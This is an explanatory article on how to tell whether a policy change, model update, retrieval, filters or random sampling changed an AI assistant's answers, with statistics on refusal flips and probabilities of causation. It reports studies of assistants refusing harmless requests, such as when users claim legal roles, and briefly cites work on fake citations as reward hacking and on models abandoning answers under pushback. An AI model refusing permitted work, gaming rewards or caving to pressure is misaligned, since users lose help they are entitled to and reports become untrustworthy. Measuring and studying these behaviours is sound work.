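# Did the policy, the model, retrieval or chance change an AI system's behaviour?

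## What can change between two runs of the same AI system

Companies build AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude around a large language model, a network that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Training stores what the network learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers. The companies add instructions, filters, search tools, settings and the software that runs everything on their servers, and each of these can alter an answer. Users interact with the served system, which consists of the weights and all these additions.

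A run is one execution of the system on one request, from input to final answer. Two runs on the same request often give different results, for more than one possible reason. The company may have revised its behaviour policy, the rules on what the assistant may do and how it should answer. Each dated state of those rules is a policy version. If an assistant answers a question in September and declines it in November, a new policy version is an obvious possible cause, but several other parts of the system could also have changed in that time.

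### The path of one request

Suppose a parent types: "How much children's ibuprofen can I give my four-year-old?"

An input filter may check the question first. This is usually a classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories such as allowed and disallowed. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the classifiers around it as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, expected them to catch some harmless requests, and said they acted in under 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, once a conversation has gone to a substitute model, later requests can keep going there for about an hour without the first model running at all.

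The system prompt, text that the operator places before the user's request to instruct the model, can also change. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and that updates to it do not reach developers who call the models from their own programs. A question typed into the app therefore reaches the model with different text in front of it than the same question sent by a program. The text also varies within the app. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) include a slot for the current date and time, and they list reminders that Anthropic may send when a classifier flags the user's message. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reports asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt never mentions. According to its reply, further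 blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic does confirm that chats with web search turned on use unpublished versions of the prompt.

The system may then fetch documents or search results and add them to what the model reads. This step, called retrieval, can determine the parent's answer. Since October 2026 the Haiku prompt has required the model to take a child's dose only from the product's label, and to state no amount unless that label is in the conversation. If a search finds the label on Monday but not on Tuesday, the model gives the parent a dose on Monday and a referral to a pharmacist on Tuesday, even though the policy and the model's weights are the same on both days.

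Now the model writes. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the serving software converts the scores into probabilities, and it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The model then takes the lengthened text as its input and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the high scorers. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

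$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In a simplified case, the model has two possible first tokens. "I" has a score of 2 and leads towards "I can't give an amount", while "Give" has a score of 1 and leads towards a dose. At a temperature of 1, 73% of runs start with "I". That share rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability. Every later token builds on the first, so chance in the first draw can determine whether the parent gets a dose. At a temperature of 1, two otherwise identical runs would start with different tokens about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27).

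Reasoning length is another setting, like temperature, that can change between runs. Many current models reason before they answer, and the operator decides how long they may do so. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings and, by accident, on a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got shorter reasoning, although the model's name had not changed.

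Last, an output filter may check the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. On Anthropic's developer platform, the filter can block an answer halfway through. If the developer has set up a substitute model and is streaming the text, the substitute continues the unfinished answer, so two models have written one reply. The substitute starts afresh if the developer asked for the reply in one piece. Someone who saves only the text may also be unable to tell a filter's block from a refusal that the model itself wrote. Anthropic notes in a billing guide that both return the same stop reason, and that a separate field shows which classifier acted.

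Larger deployments have even more parts. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) add stored memories, tool calls, human reviewers and routing between models. They argue that evaluators should judge the whole system rather than just the model inside it. They propose a way to account for these parts and report no experiment to support it, but their list is reasonable.

### Where a behaviour policy can sit

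An operator can put its rules into text given to the model at run time, into a separate classifier, or into the weights through training. Most large providers combine all three, and a "new version" means something different for each.

Changes to run-time text are the easiest to follow from outside. Between 15 October 2025 and 9 November 2026, Anthropic published six dated system prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, a model with a single fixed identifier. The January 2026 prompt has no rule about children's medicines. Under the 7 October 2026 prompt, the model must not give an amount for a child without the label, even a figure from memory or one calculated from the child's weight, and must refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor instead. Adults asking about their own medicine still get the standard dose. A new prompt takes effect when the operator swaps the text, with no change to the weights,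 and anyone who has both versions can compare them line by line.

A prompt with a new date may keep some of its old rules. The prompts of 23 October and 9 November contain the same medicine rule, word for word, but describe Anthropic's products differently. If the parent's answer changed between those two dates, the medicine rule could not have caused the change. Between January and October, Anthropic also rewrote its rules on weapons, illegal drugs and self-harm, so comparing those two versions tests many edits at once.

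The second place to put a policy is in a classifier separate from the main model. Traditionally, developers collect thousands of examples, label them under a written policy and train the classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents the alternative, a policy-conditioned classifier, which takes the written rules and the content to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can edit the rules without changing the classifier's weights. They can also start from rules written by others, such as the teen safety policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

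The SingGuard Team (2026), in *SingGuard*, put the idea in a formula. For content $x$ and an active policy $P$, the classifier computes

$$f(x, P) \rightarrow (y, z, c)$$

where $y$ is the label, safe or unsafe, $z$ is an optional passage of reasoning, and $c$ is the rule that the content broke. Because $P$ is an input, one piece of content can get different labels. An answer that gives the parent a dose is unsafe under a rule against dosing advice for children, and safe once someone adds an exemption for doses copied from the label.

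A classifier can learn to associate the look of the content with a particular label and keep applying that label when the rules change. To discourage this, the SingGuard Team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained its classifier on the same content under rules that the team had widened, narrowed or given exemptions, with the correct label worked out for each version. On tests with changing rules, the classifier's average accuracy was 74%, against 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. About a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong, so an operator who edits the rules cannot assume that the classifier's behaviour has changed to match. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat one that reasons from the policy.

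Developers can apply such a classifier to the user's request or the assistant's answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks either or both against rules that the operator supplies. An update may bring new rules or a newly trained classifier without changing the model that writes the answers. OpenAI often launches a model with stricter rules in its internal classifier and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. An assistant could therefore refuse less in its second month than in its first with no change to the model.

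The third thing that can change is the model's training. OpenAI's Model Spec, most recently revised on 18 August 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document is a target for training. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, training may lag behind a revision, and models sometimes learn things in training that contradict it. The date on the Model Spec is therefore a poor guide to when the assistant changed. For changes made through training, a new version means a new set of weights.

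Anthropic has a comparable document, called Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses it to generate training examples and rank candidate answers. An edit to such a document reaches users only through another round of training, and two rounds under the same policy can produce different behaviour.

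### Product names and underlying models

A fair comparison of policy versions should use the same underlying model in both runs, meaning the same trained weights. Product names don't reliably identify the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are offered to separate groups of customers, but Anthropic states that they are one underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. A tester who found that Fable blocked a request that Mythos answered would therefore have learned only about the safeguards.

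A change is harder to detect when the system keeps the same name. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name and promised fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. In its note, OpenAI did not specify whether it had retrained the model or rewritten the instructions. In an earlier note, of 22 January, it labelled a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality a system prompt update. Providers can also change a model without announcing it.

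"Underlying model" is a clearer term than "base model", which has two meanings. People who compare two configurations of an assistant may use "base model" for the model that both share. Machine-learning researchers more often mean a network at an earlier stage, before it is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If a company trains one such network further in two different ways, two runs can share a base model in the researchers' sense and still have quite different weights.

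### Refusal, caution and form

When people ask whether a policy changed an answer, the features that matter most are refusal, caution and form. Refusal is whether the assistant declines all or part of the request. Caution covers the warnings, hedges and referrals that accompany any help it gives. Form is the answer's length, layout and tone.

All three can change together. For example, the parent might ask about ibuprofen in September and get three bullet points, "Dose: N ml", "Repeat: every 6 to 8 hours" and "Limit: 4 doses a day", with an actual figure in place of N. In November the same question might get a short paragraph: "I can't give an amount without the label of the product you have. If you copy it here, I can help you read it. Please check with a pharmacist first if she takes any other medicine." The November answer leaves out the dose, adds a warning and uses prose instead of a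 list. Its refusal label changes from "complied" to "refused in part". A change of label between two runs on the same request is called a flip.

Both answers are invented. A rule like the one in the Haiku prompt would explain the missing number and perhaps the pharmacist, but not the missing bullet points, since it contains nothing about layout. A search that failed to find the label, an unlucky first token, or a filter that handed the question to another model could also have removed the number.

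## The argument from a controlled comparison to a cause

The two answers to the parent's question cannot show why the dose disappeared, because too much may have changed between September and November. A tester can learn more by running the question again, many times, under both policy versions, while keeping everything else the same. Suppose the assistant refuses more often under the new version. The argument for blaming that version has four premises:

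1. The runs differ only in policy version.
2. The difference in their answers is larger than the difference between sets of identical runs.
3. The judge, meaning the model or person who labels the answers, labels them equally well under both versions.
4. The content of the policy made the difference, rather than its length, position or wording.

Therefore, the new policy version caused the difference.

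Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that replacing one text with the other changed the behaviour. Premise 4 adds that the rules in the new text were responsible. The distinction matters to an operator, because softening one of the rules will not reduce refusals if they rose only because the new prompt is longer.

### Defining the effect

Statisticians define an effect by comparing potential outcomes, the results that the same case would have under each of two conditions. Here the case is a request and the conditions are the policy versions. For request $i$ and version $v$, let $Y_i(v)$ be 1 if the assistant refuses and 0 if it does not. Each run uses only one version, so nobody can observe both outcomes for it. By repeating the request, however, a tester can estimate the probability of refusal under each version, $p_i(v)$. The effect on request $i$, and the average effect over a set of $n$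 requests, are

$$\tau_i = p_i(2) - p_i(1), \qquad \bar{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

If the assistant refuses the parent's question in 30% of runs under version 1 and 60% under version 2, the effect on that request is 30 percentage points.

The average effect depends on which requests are in the test set. For example, a new version might tighten the rules on children's medicines and relax those on adults', so that refusals rise by 40 percentage points on questions about children and fall by 40 points on questions about adults. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, the average effect is zero, even though the new version changed the refusal rate on every request. If nine in ten questions are about adults, refusals fall by an average of 32 points.

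Real effects can vary this much too. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) began harmless requests with a short statement claiming that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. On 1,000 English test questions, the statement raised Gemma 4 E4B's refusal rate from 10.7% to 21.8%. When the same model was asked to extract information from paragraphs of real Swiss judgments, also in English, it refused 0.5% of the time without the statement and 0.1% with it. The effect also varied by language. With the test questions and the statement translated into French, the refusal rate of another model, Apertus 8B, rose from 1.4% to 25.1%, but in German it rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%.

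An average effect therefore means little unless the tester also says which requests were tested and reports the effects on groups of them. To estimate what users will notice, the tester should sample requests in proportion to real use. To test one rule, it is better to choose requests that the rule covers and add some that it does not, where the effect should be close to zero.

### Keeping everything else the same

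A tester who changes the policy may unknowingly get a different model at the same time. The first safeguard is to fix the model's dated identifier, the temperature, the reasoning length, the tools and any retrieved documents. The tester also logs these settings and documents for every run, along with the time, the full input and the raw output.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several OpenAI models on one scientific prediction task for 18 months. GPT-4o's error differed from its average by as much as 43%, which the paper attributes to a change in the service on 20 November 2024. Anyone who had tested an old policy on the 19th and a new one on the 21st could have mistaken that shift for an effect of the new policy.

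Pinning a dated model does not remove every difference between test runs. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics problem to one dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score showed no long-term trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles that together spanned about 14% of the marking scale. They suggest server load as a possible cause. They measured scores on a single problem, not refusals, so the figure may not carry over to policy tests. But if refusal rates swung as widely, a tester who ran version 1 of a policy at one time of day and version 2 at another could find a difference of about 14 percentage points even if the two versions were identical.

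The remedy is to interleave the versions in random order. With 50 requests, two versions and ten repeats, the tester lists all 1,000 runs, shuffles the list and sends the runs in that order. Any change in the service then affects both versions about equally. Simple alternation would also deal with slow drift, but a regular cycle in the service could coincide with the alternation. Random order also makes the policy version independent of everything else that varies from run to run, including things nobody thought to log.

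It also helps to run the experiment quickly and then check for drift. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of AI-written programs, logged when each of its 320 requests was sent. It kept eight requests in progress at a time, so the experiment finished quickly, and the differences between its first and second halves looked like noise.

None of this is possible with answers saved months ago. The tester has to find the old policy text and run it alongside the new one. The result describes the system as it is now, which may not be the system the parent used in November.

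### Comparing the difference with chance

Because the model samples its words at random, two sets of runs under the same policy will differ. A difference between versions is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than this chance difference. The tester can measure the chance difference with a null comparison, which compares two sets of runs under the same version. It uses the same requests and the same number of runs as the main test, and its runs are shuffled into the same list.

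Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show how easily people could mistake ordinary variation for a change. They used language models to rank candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, and decided in advance that identical requests sent a day apart had to reach an agreement of 0.99. The requests reached 0.78. A follow-up experiment counted against an overnight change to the model as the explanation, because agreement was almost as low between requests sent on the same day (0.805) as between requests sent on different days (0.800). A tester who compares two policy versions without a null comparison can likewise blame the new policy for flips that the old one would also have produced.

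### Labelling both versions equally well

A judge who knows that an answer came from the stricter policy may be quicker to call it a refusal. Testers prevent this by hiding the policy version from the judge. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under 72 system prompts while holding the requests fixed. They gave their judge, a language model, only the answer, without the request, the system prompt or the name of the tested model. A policy comparison does not require hiding the request, and doing so makes some labels harder to assign, because partial help can look like a full answer to a judge who has not seen the request.

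The same method works with people. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), human raters scored answers from ten models without knowing which model had written which. A balanced scheme varied the order of the answers between raters so that tiredness would not count against any one model.

Blinding removes the judge's expectations, but one version's answers may still be harder to label. Suppose a new policy replaces blunt refusals with friendly redirections. If the judge doesn't count some of these as refusals, the measured refusal rate will fall even though the assistant helps no more often. The tester should therefore check a sample of labels from each version by hand. Kucherenko and colleagues made a similar check when the supreme court statement had little effect on Apertus in German. They read German answers that their detector had labelled as non-refusals and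 confirmed that the model had complied.

### Separating content from form

A new rule usually comes with extra text, so the policy's content and length change together. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) analyses the same problem for texts that people read. One of its examples is an article with factual errors that also uses inflammatory language. In the paper's terms, the natural effect of the errors includes the influence of whatever tends to come with them, while the isolated effect is that of the errors alone, averaged over possible variations in the rest of the text. A direct comparison of two policy versions measures the effect of a rule together with the other changes to the text, but premise 4 is about the rule alone.

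The length of a prompt can by itself change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and padded the tasks with random tokens. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by half or more from about 80%. Both models' task performance also worsened faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. A policy edit adds far less text, so its length probably has a much smaller effect. But because the two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions, a tester cannot correct for length by assuming that longer prompts make models more cautious.

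A placebo can control for length and position. The tester takes the old policy and inserts neutral text of the same length and layout where the new rule would go. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, makes this a two-step rule in which a treatment must do better than no treatment, and then better than a placebo of the same form. İşcan applied the rule to small models that write code, giving them information about errors to guide new attempts. On 40 problems that the models had failed to solve earlier, they passed the public tests on 10 with the real error information and on 12 with a placebo that kept the form but removed the relevant content. The comparison showed no benefit from the content, although İşcan did not test whether the real information and the placebo were equivalent.

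Answer length may need its own control, since a policy that asks for warnings also makes answers longer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) offers a useful example. It compared a prompt that asked for academic citations with one that asked for an answer of similar length but did not mention citations or sources. This separates the effect of asking for citations from the effect of asking for a longer answer.

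To control for wording, the tester writes several versions of the old policy and several of the new one, each keeping that policy's rules but phrasing them differently. If the rules are responsible, behaviour under the new policy should differ from behaviour under the old one in the same direction whatever the phrasing, and by more than it varies between rewordings of the same policy.

The evidence suggests that testing one wording is not enough. Kucherenko and colleagues reworded their supreme court statement, keeping the length and style similar, and tried both versions on 200 harmless English requests about sexual topics. Llama 3.1 8B refused 15 requests under one wording and 16 under the other. Apertus refused 29 with the original wording and 55 with the new one. Both wordings raised refusals well above the rate without any statement, so the claim of authority does seem to have an effect.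 But a tester who tried only one wording on Apertus could have reported either figure as the effect of the claim. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three wordings for each kind of prompt and pooled the results, which makes their averages less dependent on any one phrase but does not show how much the phrasing mattered.

Rewording can also change the meaning by accident. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied how models react when a user disputes their answer, with five wordings for each kind of objection. The models appeared to abandon their answer in 0.9% of cases after one wording, but in 25% to 30% after three others. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider, and the models responded to the framing instead. When a user wrote that the model's friends disagreed, for example, models replied that they had no friends. The researchers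 graded the doubtful answers a second time but kept the faulty wordings, because rewriting them after seeing the results would have let the results shape the test. For a policy test, somebody should compare the rewordings rule by rule before the first run.

### From a changed rate to a single refusal

Suppose all four premises hold and version 2 has raised refusals of the parent's question from 30% to 60%. Version 2 then explains the increase, but that does not prove it caused the particular refusal the parent received. The assistant already refused 30% of the time under version 1, so it might have refused the parent under that version too.

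Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much the rates can reveal about a single case. Their probability of necessity, $PN$, is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. Here it is the chance that a refusal under version 2 would not have happened under version 1. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the refusal rates under the two versions, then

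$$\frac{\max(0,\; r_2 - r_1)}{r_2} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(r_2,\; 1 - r_1)}{r_2}$$

With rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%, and the upper bound is 0.6/0.6, or 100%.

To see why, imagine 100 runs and suppose we knew how each would end under either version. Version 2 produces 60 refusals and version 1 produces 30. At one extreme, all 30 of the version 1 refusals are among the 60, so the other 30, half of the 60, occur only under version 2. At the other extreme, the version 1 refusals all fall among the 40 runs in which the assistant complies under version 2, so none of the 60 would have been a refusal under version 1. The measured rates are compatible with both extremes and everything in between.

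The bounds assume no confounding, meaning that which version a run gets is unrelated to how that run would turn out under either version. Running the versions in random order ensures this in an experiment. The assumption can easily fail in ordinary use, for example if an operator introduces version 2 first in a medical app, where users ask questions that the assistant would refuse more often under either version. The bounds require little else. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) points out that they assume nothing about the underlying causal structure except that it is consistent with the data.

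If we also assume that version 2 never prevents a refusal that version 1 would have produced, the range for the probability narrows to exactly 50%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. A policy that is stricter overall can still violate it by leading the model to answer in some runs where it would have refused before.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a cause as responsible when it more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity must then be above 50%. In the parent's case, the risk exactly doubles. With a smaller effect, the range of possible probabilities becomes very wide. If refusals rise from 50% to 60%, the chance that version 2 was necessary for a given refusal is between 17% and 83%, and more runs won't narrow that range.

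Part of the difficulty is deciding what "the same run under version 1" means for a system that draws its words at random. If the imagined run makes new random draws, it has a 30% chance of refusal whatever happened under version 2, so the probability of necessity is 70%. If it keeps the same draws, that probability could be anywhere between the bounds. Tian and Pearl discuss using the bounds to make decisions, but they assume background conditions that are unknown but fixed, and say that intrinsic randomness needs a separate method.

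Kuroki (2012) proved in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that more information about each case can narrow the range. In a policy test, that information can be the request itself. Suppose a tester pools equal numbers of runs on two requests and finds the same rise in refusals, from 30% to 60%. For the first request, refusals rose from 0% to 60%, while for the second they stayed at 60%. Every version 2 refusal of the first request was due to version 2, because version 1 never refused it. For the second request, between 0% and 67% of version 2 refusals were due to version 2. Across both requests, the range is now 50% to 83% instead of 50% to 100%, and the tester knows that the half of version 2 refusals that came from the first request were due to version 2.

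### An update that also changes the tools

Suppose version 2 requires the model to have the product's label before it gives a child's dose, and the same update switches off web search. The model now refuses to give the parent a dose. It might have found the label and given the dose if search had stayed on, and it might have given the dose from memory under the old rules, even without search. The refusal may therefore have required both changes.

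The runs before and after this update differ in more than policy version, unless "policy version" means the whole update. A tester may define it that way and still have a sound experiment, but the conclusion will be about the whole update, not the rule. To learn about the rule, the tester has to compare the old and new rules with search on, and again with search off.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) took a similar approach with an AI agent. The researchers translated three documents that the agent used, including its tool descriptions, one at a time and all together. They ran the three single changes in one batch and the combined change in another, at least a day apart. The gap between translating only the tool descriptions and translating everything was just 1.11 percentage points, and the paper warns that a change by the provider between batches could have affected it.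 Researchers who change one component at a time still need to interleave the runs.

A changelog cannot replace these runs. It may list only the changes the operator chose to mention, and it may be as vague as OpenAI's note on GPT-5.5 Instant. Even a complete and accurate changelog would give only a list of possible causes. If it had one entry about children's medicines and another about web search, either change could explain why the assistant refused the parent, and the changelog could not show how the assistant would have answered with only one of them in place.

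### A model that cites a rule

The assistant may also explain its refusal: "I can't give an amount because my guidelines require the product's label." This explanation is part of the output, just like the refusal, so it isn't direct evidence of the cause. A rule in the prompt can appear in the explanation even if the answer would have been the same without it. Explanations also sometimes include rules that are not in the prompt.

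Even if the model is right about why it refused, its reason may not explain the difference between two versions, because both may contain the rule it cites. For example, Anthropic's prompts of 23 October and 9 November both contain the medicine rule.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) checks whether models follow the safety policies they state for themselves. Some refusals include no rule to check. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images, and GPT-4.1 replies only that it can't help with that.

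When a model does cite a rule, the tester can test that explanation by replacing the rule in version 2 with neutral text of the same length and running the request again alongside the full version. If the assistant still refuses in about 60% of runs, the rule was not responsible for the increase, however often the model cites it. If refusals fall back to about 30%, the rule was necessary for the increase. Even then, the chance that the parent's own refusal depended on the rule could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

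## Random variation between identical runs

Under the same policy version, the system can answer the parent's question with a dose in one run and refuse in the next. One reason is that it draws tokens at random. Another is that the arithmetic behind the token scores changes slightly with the load on the server.

### Sampling and borderline requests

Suppose the assistant refuses a request with probability $p$. Two independent runs disagree if the first refuses and the second complies, or the other way round. Each of these has probability $p(1-p)$, so

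$$P(\text{flip}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Two identical runs are most likely to disagree when the refusal probability $p$ is 0.5, and they then disagree half the time. The assistant refuses the parent's question in 30% of runs under version 1, so 42% of pairs of runs disagree. For a request that it refuses 99% of the time, only 2% of pairs disagree.

Borderline requests therefore produce most of the noise in a test. Suppose a test has 100 requests, and the assistant refuses 90 of them either 1% or 99% of the time and the other 10 half the time. Two runs of the test under the same policy will differ on about seven requests, and about five of those will be borderline.

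One run under each version provides very little evidence about a single request. With refusal rates of 30% under version 1 and 60% under version 2, one run of the parent's question under each version gives different outcomes 54% of the time, compared with 42% for two version 1 runs. In 12% of the pairs with one run from each version, the assistant refuses under the more lenient version and complies under the stricter one.

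### Arithmetic at temperature 0

Answers can vary between identical runs even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

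Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions, and therefore the rounding, changes from run to run. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. An identical batch would give an identical result every time, but users can't control who else is sending requests. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher and so change the rest of the answer.

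The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

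This consistency slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the improved version of these kernels and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version, which it recommends mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

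Batch-invariant kernels also work only while the model, software and hardware stay the same, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix several types of processor. The paper describes another way that one user's request can affect someone else's. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and because these parts have limited capacity, other requests in the batch can influence which of them handle the token.

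Outside testers often can't set the temperature to 0. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Testers have to measure the noise in such models because they can't eliminate it.

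### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with between 7 and 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request under 20 sampling settings, which combined four temperatures with five seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

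| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The columns for single temperatures show the share of requests whose label changed at least once in five runs. These rates are higher than a tester would see between two runs, because each extra run is another chance for the label to change. If the assistant refuses a request 95% of the time, two runs disagree in about 10% of cases, five runs include at least one disagreement in 23%, and twenty runs in 64%.

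The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, and 11.4% flipped when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Many of the flips were therefore between outright refusal and partial help.

A single run still usually gives the same label as the majority of runs on requests like these. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority of all 20 runs in 92.5% of cases. When the temperature was fixed and one run was compared with the majority of five, agreement was 98.7% at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single run is also counted in the majority vote.

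The disagreements clustered in certain subjects. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern fits the formula because the model complied with the copyright requests in 46% of runs, close to the rate at which two runs disagree most often. Every request in the set was harmful, so a test of a medicine rule with many reasonable questions near the edge of the policy could easily be noisier.

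In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the effect of batching alone by sending the same prompts to the server at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes. In the first of four studies, on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, the label changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then had 63 of the apparent changes checked by hand, and only 17 were real. Most of the others were refusals in different words that the automatic scoring had mislabelled. The corrected rate for safety prompts was about 0.16%, although this depends on one reviewer's judgement.

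An ablation confirmed the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study, once with standard software and once with batch-invariant kernels. The standard software reproduced 22 of the label changes, while the batch-invariant kernels produced no changes in either the labels or the text.

A larger study of 15 models found flip rates from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more between batch sizes also flipped more often. Flips from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so this noise may not cancel out if one version runs on a busier server than the other. This is another reason to interleave the runs.

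Sampling was the larger source of noise in Larsen's four models. The flip rate at a temperature of 1 was between 1.5 times (Qwen 3 8B) and 4.6 times (Llama 3.1 8B) the rate at 0, where only arithmetic and labelling errors cause flips. The real difference is probably larger, because at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 flipped at a temperature of 0 did so only because the judge gave identical texts different labels. Kadadekar's much lower rates also suggest that sampling is the larger source, but they come from smaller models, other prompts and a different way of counting.

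Neither study tested models as large as those behind the main commercial assistants. The Feynman experiment did use a large model, but it recorded changes in wording, not refusals. In large models too, sampling probably causes more variation than rounding errors, since a rounding error matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, while a random draw can choose a different token at any step. A tester would have to measure how often such models flip.

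### Why a fixed seed does not keep two runs in step

Giving both versions the same seed, so that the software uses the same sequence of random numbers in both runs, may not remove the noise. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, and that consistent arithmetic also requires batch-invariant serving. Even ordinary seeded sampling can depend on the batch, so LMSYS wrote a sampling function that ties the random numbers to each request's own seed.

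Even then, a shared seed helps only until the two texts diverge. Suppose the first token of the answer to the parent is "I" with probability 73% under version 1 and 80% under version 2, and is otherwise "Give". The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "I" if the number is below that probability. A draw of 0.50 produces "I" under both versions, but a draw of 0.76 produces "Give" under version 1 and "I" under version 2. With shared draws, the first tokens differ 7% of the time, compared with 36% for independent draws.

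Using the same random numbers helps less once the two runs' outputs differ. If the first token is "Give" in one run and "I" in the other, both runs use the same number to choose the second token but apply it to different probabilities. A draw of 0.31 might select "her" after "Give" and "can't" after "I". The same happens with each later token, so the outcomes become less and less related.

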